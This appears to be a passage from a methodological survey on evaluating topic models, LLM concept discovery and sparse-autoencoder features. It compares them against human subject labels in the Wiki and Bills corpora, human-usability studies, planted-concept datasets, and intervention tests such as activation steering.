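### Other sensible ways to divide the documents

The coders sorted bills by policy area, but they could also have sorted them by the tool each bill uses (such as a tax credit, a grant or a ban), by who benefits, or by cost. Suppose a method returned the concept "creates a tax credit", which is true of many bills. Those bills belong to several policy areas, so the concept would have a low F1 with each area and would be counted as a mistake.

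LLooM, the method of Lam and colleagues, returned some concepts narrower than the human labels. They report "Band Formation" and "Musician's Career" among articles labelled as music, and a concept about using education to develop communities among education bills. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes learns a group that "disagrees with the reference but is still meaningful".

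The same problem affects clustering in general. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) points out that researchers often borrow datasets built for classification and treat the class labels as the true clusters. The labels are by definition the right answers for a classifier, whose task is to predict them, but not for a clustering method. Two classes may lie so close together in the data that a single cluster is the sensible answer.

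One reply is that a set of labels can be a useful standard without being the only good one. *An Information-Theoretic External Cluster-Validity Measure* (2013) argues that if people have sorted a collection into groups they find appropriate, the intended users would be happy with an algorithm that produced the same groups. It concludes that comparing an algorithm's groups with human classes, when they exist, is usually the most reliable check.

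The labels also have practical advantages. The editors and coders had no stake in any discovery method, and any laboratory can repeat a test on the same labels. Bills has 114 subtopics and tens of thousands of labelled documents, all available for free. By contrast, experts took six months to label the disaster-preparedness collection that Li and colleagues used in a small follow-up to their study of TENOR, an interactive labelling tool.

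A more serious possibility is that no method could discover the labels from the data. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) raises this doubt about a large archive of labelled time series. In an earlier study, very few datasets had any grouping that even slightly resembled the labels, and trying a wider range of groupings helped only marginally. An adjusted Rand index below 0.05 was as poor a match as randomly shuffling or replacing more than 80% of the true labels.

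The text of Wiki and Bills contains much of the information behind the labels. In experiments by Hoyle and colleagues, LDA, which uses only word counts, reached an adjusted Rand index of up to 0.37 on Wiki and 0.34 on Bills against the narrowest labels. If LDA can find the articles about tropical storms from word counts, a method that misses them has a weakness its users should know about. Finding them is weaker evidence that a method works well, because the category may have been easy to find.

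### What subject labels leave out

The labels record what a document is about, but not its tone, style, stance or reasoning. For example, one bill in the collection would halve the tax on a barrel of beer, while another would raise the tax on small cigars. A method that separated tax cuts from tax increases would find a politically important difference, but it would get no credit if both bills had the same label. Wiki is even less useful for testing whether a method detects tone, because Wikipedia requires its editors to write neutrally.

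Two case studies by Lam and colleagues show what such concepts can add. They asked two researchers to each re-examine a collection they had already published on, first with BERTopic and then with LLooM. One studied hostility between political parties on social media. An LLooM concept about party positions led this researcher to an unexpected pattern of attacks on the other party's stances. The researcher then wrote a new concept for posts that mention a crisis caused by a policy. Labels such as "immigration" or "health" would not have captured either kind of post.

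One researcher rated 18 of 20 LLooM concepts as helpful, compared with 5 of 8 BERTopic topics. The other rated all 16 LLooM concepts as helpful, compared with 8 of 12 BERTopic topics. Two people are too few to measure LLooM's advantage, but both knew their collections well enough to notice an empty or misleading concept.

One argument for subject labels is that most users of topic models want to sort documents into categories. Hoyle and colleagues sampled 50 studies from outside computer science that used topic models on text. In 94% of them, the researchers used the topics to discover categories for people to read, and in 64% they used the topic proportions to code individual texts. Wiki and Bills test this use, at least where the categories are subjects.

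### Categories that readers might not form

Hoyle and colleagues treat a topic model as one coder in a content analysis and the existing labels as another, but they acknowledge that, as far as they know, the Wiki categories did not come from such an analysis. Wikipedia editors needed lists of manageable length, which may be why one category covers battles since 1800 and another covers roads in the northeastern United States. The scheme used to label Bills has trained coders and a detailed codebook, but its designers wanted categories that would work for many kinds of government document over many decades. Some of these categories may be administrative conveniences that no reader would form from the documents alone and that a language model need not represent.

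Agreement between two coders also doesn't show that their categories are valid, meaning that the categories measure what a researcher wants to study. Hoyle and colleagues leave validity out of their tests because it is hard to assess without a specific research question. They planned a follow-up in which subject experts would analyse the same documents from scratch, which would show how closely people reproduce the existing labels.

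### Judging topics by whether people can use them

*ProxAnn* provides some evidence about which categories readers form. Each participant sees a topic's 15 top words and seven of its documents, and writes a name for the category they share. The participant then rates how well seven more documents fit that category, from 1 to 5, and ranks them by how well they represent it. These seven range from documents that score high for the topic to one that scores near zero.

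The study covered LDA, BERTopic and CTM, a neural topic model that uses both word counts and document embeddings. The researchers took eight topics from each model on each corpus and recruited at least four people per topic, then removed careless participants. The table shows the remaining participants' average agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Corpus | Source of the groups | Agreement on fit | Agreement on ranking |
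|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | LDA | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Wiki | CTM | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Wiki | BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Bills | LDA | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Bills | CTM | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Bills | BERTopic | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Wiki | Human labels (pilot study) | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The last row comes from a pilot study of six groups, each made up of the articles with one Wiki label. Participants agreed more about these groups than about any model's topics, so at least some of the editors' categories are easy for readers to recognise. But the known examples, such as video games, are broad and familiar. The pilot didn't test categories with arbitrary boundaries, and there was no equivalent for Bills.

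Agreement on Bills was low for all three models. The lowest value, −0.16, was for a BERTopic topic with top words such as "student", "school" and "higher". One participant named it "K-12 federal education legislation" and another "High School Student Initiative", while a third included education after high school. The participants' ratings of a bill on community colleges had a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.66. With four participants, the ratings must have been 1, 1, 3 and 5.

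The participants all understood that the topic was about education but disagreed about how much of education it covered. Comparing the topic with the broad labels would not reveal this problem, because bills on schools and bills on colleges both count as education.

Some low agreement values are partly due to the measure itself. When almost all the ratings are the same, the correction for chance can produce a low value even though people rarely disagree. For this reason, *ProxAnn* advises against using agreement to compare models, and instead measures how well each model's document scores correlate with people's ratings. On Wiki, LDA did best, followed by CTM and BERTopic.

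The LDA and CTM models came from the earlier study by Hoyle and colleagues, in which LDA also matched the Wiki labels better than CTM did. In this case, participants favoured the model with the better label scores, which is some evidence that label scores reflect usefulness.

Human judgements are also noisy. For each participant, the researchers ranked the topics by how well that person's ratings matched the model's scores, then compared this ranking with the one from the other participants. On Bills, the correlation was on average 0.09 for fit and 0.18 for ranking. A study with a few people per topic therefore can't reliably show which Bills topics are better, while scoring against labels gives the same result every time. Language models could provide more ratings at a lower cost, and the best ones agreed with people about individual documents at least as well as another person did, but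 they were no better than people at ranking topics consistently.

In the TENOR study, Li and colleagues gave 60 people a task closer to real research. Each had an hour to invent labels for a collection of bills and apply them. One group of 15 saw the bills in an unsorted list, while the other three groups saw them grouped by LDA, CTM or a supervised form of LDA that adjusts its topics to the participant's labels. In every group, a classifier trained on the participant's labels so far suggested which bill to label next and predicted labels for the rest.

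The predictions of all three groups with topic models matched the coders' labels better than those of the group without one. CTM did best on purity and on chance-corrected versions of the Rand index and mutual information. Participants also relied on its keywords more than on LDA's, which Li and colleagues describe as too general to help with individual documents.

CTM did better than LDA in one study of human use and worse in another, perhaps because the tasks differed. A specific topic can suggest a label that a participant wouldn't have thought of, while a broader topic may be easier to understand and apply consistently. Testing how useful topics are to people therefore doesn't provide a single standard either, because a topic can be useful for one task and not for another.

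The TENOR study also measures participants' success by agreement with the coders' labels. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of the participants' own labels and judged 98% of them valid. This suggests that participants whose labels differed from the coders' had usually chosen another reasonable description.

### Documents with planted concepts

Another approach is to create documents whose concepts are known in advance. Lam and colleagues chose ten broad political concepts, such as healthcare, and four specific ones within each, such as mental health. They then had GPT-4 write paragraphs about politics, each five or ten sentences long, with either 20% or 40% of the sentences about one specific concept.

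LLooM and GPT-4 Turbo each covered 98% of the broad concepts, compared with 46% for BERTopic. On the specific concepts, LLooM covered 71% and GPT-4 Turbo 55%. A test with only broad labels would have shown no difference between LLooM and GPT-4 Turbo.

Planted concepts let researchers vary one thing at a time, whereas Wiki and Bills differ in length, subject and style all at once. Lam and colleagues used planted concepts to show that specific concepts were easier to find when the paragraphs were longer and when the concepts took up more of the text. The models also couldn't have memorised the answers, because the paragraphs were new.

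But the paragraphs are unusually easy to interpret. One states that "a particularly contentious issue in politics today is illegal immigration", whereas a real bill may never name its policy area. GPT-4 also both wrote the paragraphs and interpreted them, since it proposed the concepts in this version of LLooM.

Zhong and colleagues took *New York Times* articles labelled by topic and place, and translated some into Spanish, French and German. Four topics, four places and four languages give 64 combinations, and they used 20 of these as classes. One class might contain articles in English about sports in Japan. Given 5,000 articles and the class of each, a method had to work out the 12 underlying concepts.

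The full method had a mean F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.51 for directly prompting a language model. The test data partly answers the objection that documents can be divided in other ways, because each article has three correct descriptions and a method that finds only the topic will miss the other two. However, no newspaper publishes such a mixture of articles. Language is also much easier to observe than tone or stance, so a method that succeeds here might still miss those.

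### When a match is only a correlation

Even a perfect set of labels would leave open why a feature matches a category. Many of the tax bills in the collection begin with the words "Amends the Internal Revenue Code". Suppose a sample of 1,000 bills contains 60 with a tax label, and the phrase appears in 54 of these and in 30 other bills. (The numbers are invented.) A feature that responds only to the phrase would have an F1 of

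2 × 54 / (84 + 60) = 0.75

This is higher than HypotheSAEs' mean of 0.67 on Bills-5, although the feature does not represent taxation in general. Wiki has similar patterns. Articles about American state highways often open with the road's name followed by its abbreviations in brackets, so a feature for that format could match a category of roads.

What the feature responds to matters if the researcher wants to claim that a language model represents taxation, rather than just sort these documents. A simple check is to delete the phrase from some tax bills, insert it into some bills on other subjects, and see whether the feature responds to the phrase or the subject.

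A second corpus can reveal patterns that the researcher hasn't thought of. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to encode song titles in one dataset. The texts that activated it most in a second dataset suggested a different meaning, and those in a third, made up of books, suggested yet another. The paper distinguishes directions that have a consistent meaning within one dataset from those whose meaning holds across all datasets.

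Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this illusion also arose because the researchers looked only at the texts with the highest activations. Those texts can all fit a description that also fits many texts where the neuron is inactive. A good check therefore uses several datasets and includes ordinary texts from each.

Features found in Wiki could be tested on Bills, and vice versa, where the subjects overlap. If a feature matches roads in Wiki, a researcher could test whether it also activates on highway bills, which have a very different format. A feature that fails this test might still be useful for sorting Wikipedia articles, but it should have a narrower name than "roads".

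### Testing concepts by intervention

A feature can match the human labels in both corpora and still have no effect on what the model does. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) raises this concern about testing SAEs with human-defined categories, which may be meaningful to people but "may not align with internal model computations".

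They therefore chose a task for which earlier research had identified the information the model uses. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, reads sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The relevant attributes are the recipient's name, the name that appears twice, and which of the two names comes first.

For each value of each attribute, they computed a direction from labelled sentences. If a is the model's activation at a given place, the direction for Mary as the recipient is

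u(Mary) = average of a when the recipient is Mary − average of a over all sentences

Subtracting u(Mary) from an activation and adding u(John) should change the recipient to John and nothing else. Makelov and colleagues check whether a probe then classifies the recipient as John, which is a correlation. They also check whether the model predicts the same next word as it would with the activation from a sentence in which John is the recipient, which is a causal effect.

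The supervised directions show what an SAE could achieve if it found the right features. Among SAEs trained on sentences from this task, the newer designs came close to them, while the standard design did markedly worse. The SAEs did especially well when the researchers chose the features that best produced the desired change, instead of those with the highest F1 for the name. The feature that best matches a label is therefore not always the best one for changing the model's behaviour.

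Makelov and colleagues' method uses a standard based on the model's own computation. But it needs a task that researchers already understand, and nobody has a comparable account of how a language model processes a Wikipedia article. The sentences in their task also all follow a few templates, and they found that the results depended heavily on which attributes they chose.

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) uses interventions to test broader concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences for each example of a concept, such as one about the Great Pyramid that ends with "Egypt". A method receives the activations from just before the final word and must find the part of the activation space that represents the whole concept.

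To test the result, the researchers pick a random point s from that part of the space and mix it into the model's activation h while the model answers an unrelated prompt:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

where α sets the strength of the change. They repeat this with many points. If the method has found the concept of animals, the answers should mention animals, and a wide range of them. A language model rates how well the answers express the concept, how fluent they are and whether they still follow the prompt. A fourth score measures the variety of examples. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, with a maximum of 2.

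On Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, the SAE scored 0.99 and one method that finds a single direction scored 1.04. Methods that find a region with several dimensions around the concept's average activation scored between 1.54 and 1.59. Much of this advantage came from starting at that average, which the SAE method didn't do. Random points around the average scored 1.39 without using any information about direction. The SAE's low score may therefore be due as much to how the researchers used its features as to the features themselves. On larger models, prompting the model to include the concept generally worked better than the interventions.

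The benchmark also tests whether a method generalizes beyond its training examples. The researchers withheld either whole categories, such as all the mammals, or random individual examples, and many methods still led the model to mention animals that weren't in the training data. The drawback of this control is that every sentence is built around a single word at the end, while the subject of a real article or bill is spread across the whole text.

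The same kind of test would help with Wiki's category of northeastern roads. A researcher could add a matching feature to a model's activations and see whether the model writes about roads in Vermont and Maine, only about New York highways, or about any subject in the style of a highway article. These outcomes would distinguish a feature for the category from one for New York highways or one for a writing style, even if all three had similar F1 scores. But this would show only what the feature can make the model do. To find out whether the model normally relies on the feature, the researcher would also have to remove it while the model reads about roads and check whether the model's predictions get worse.
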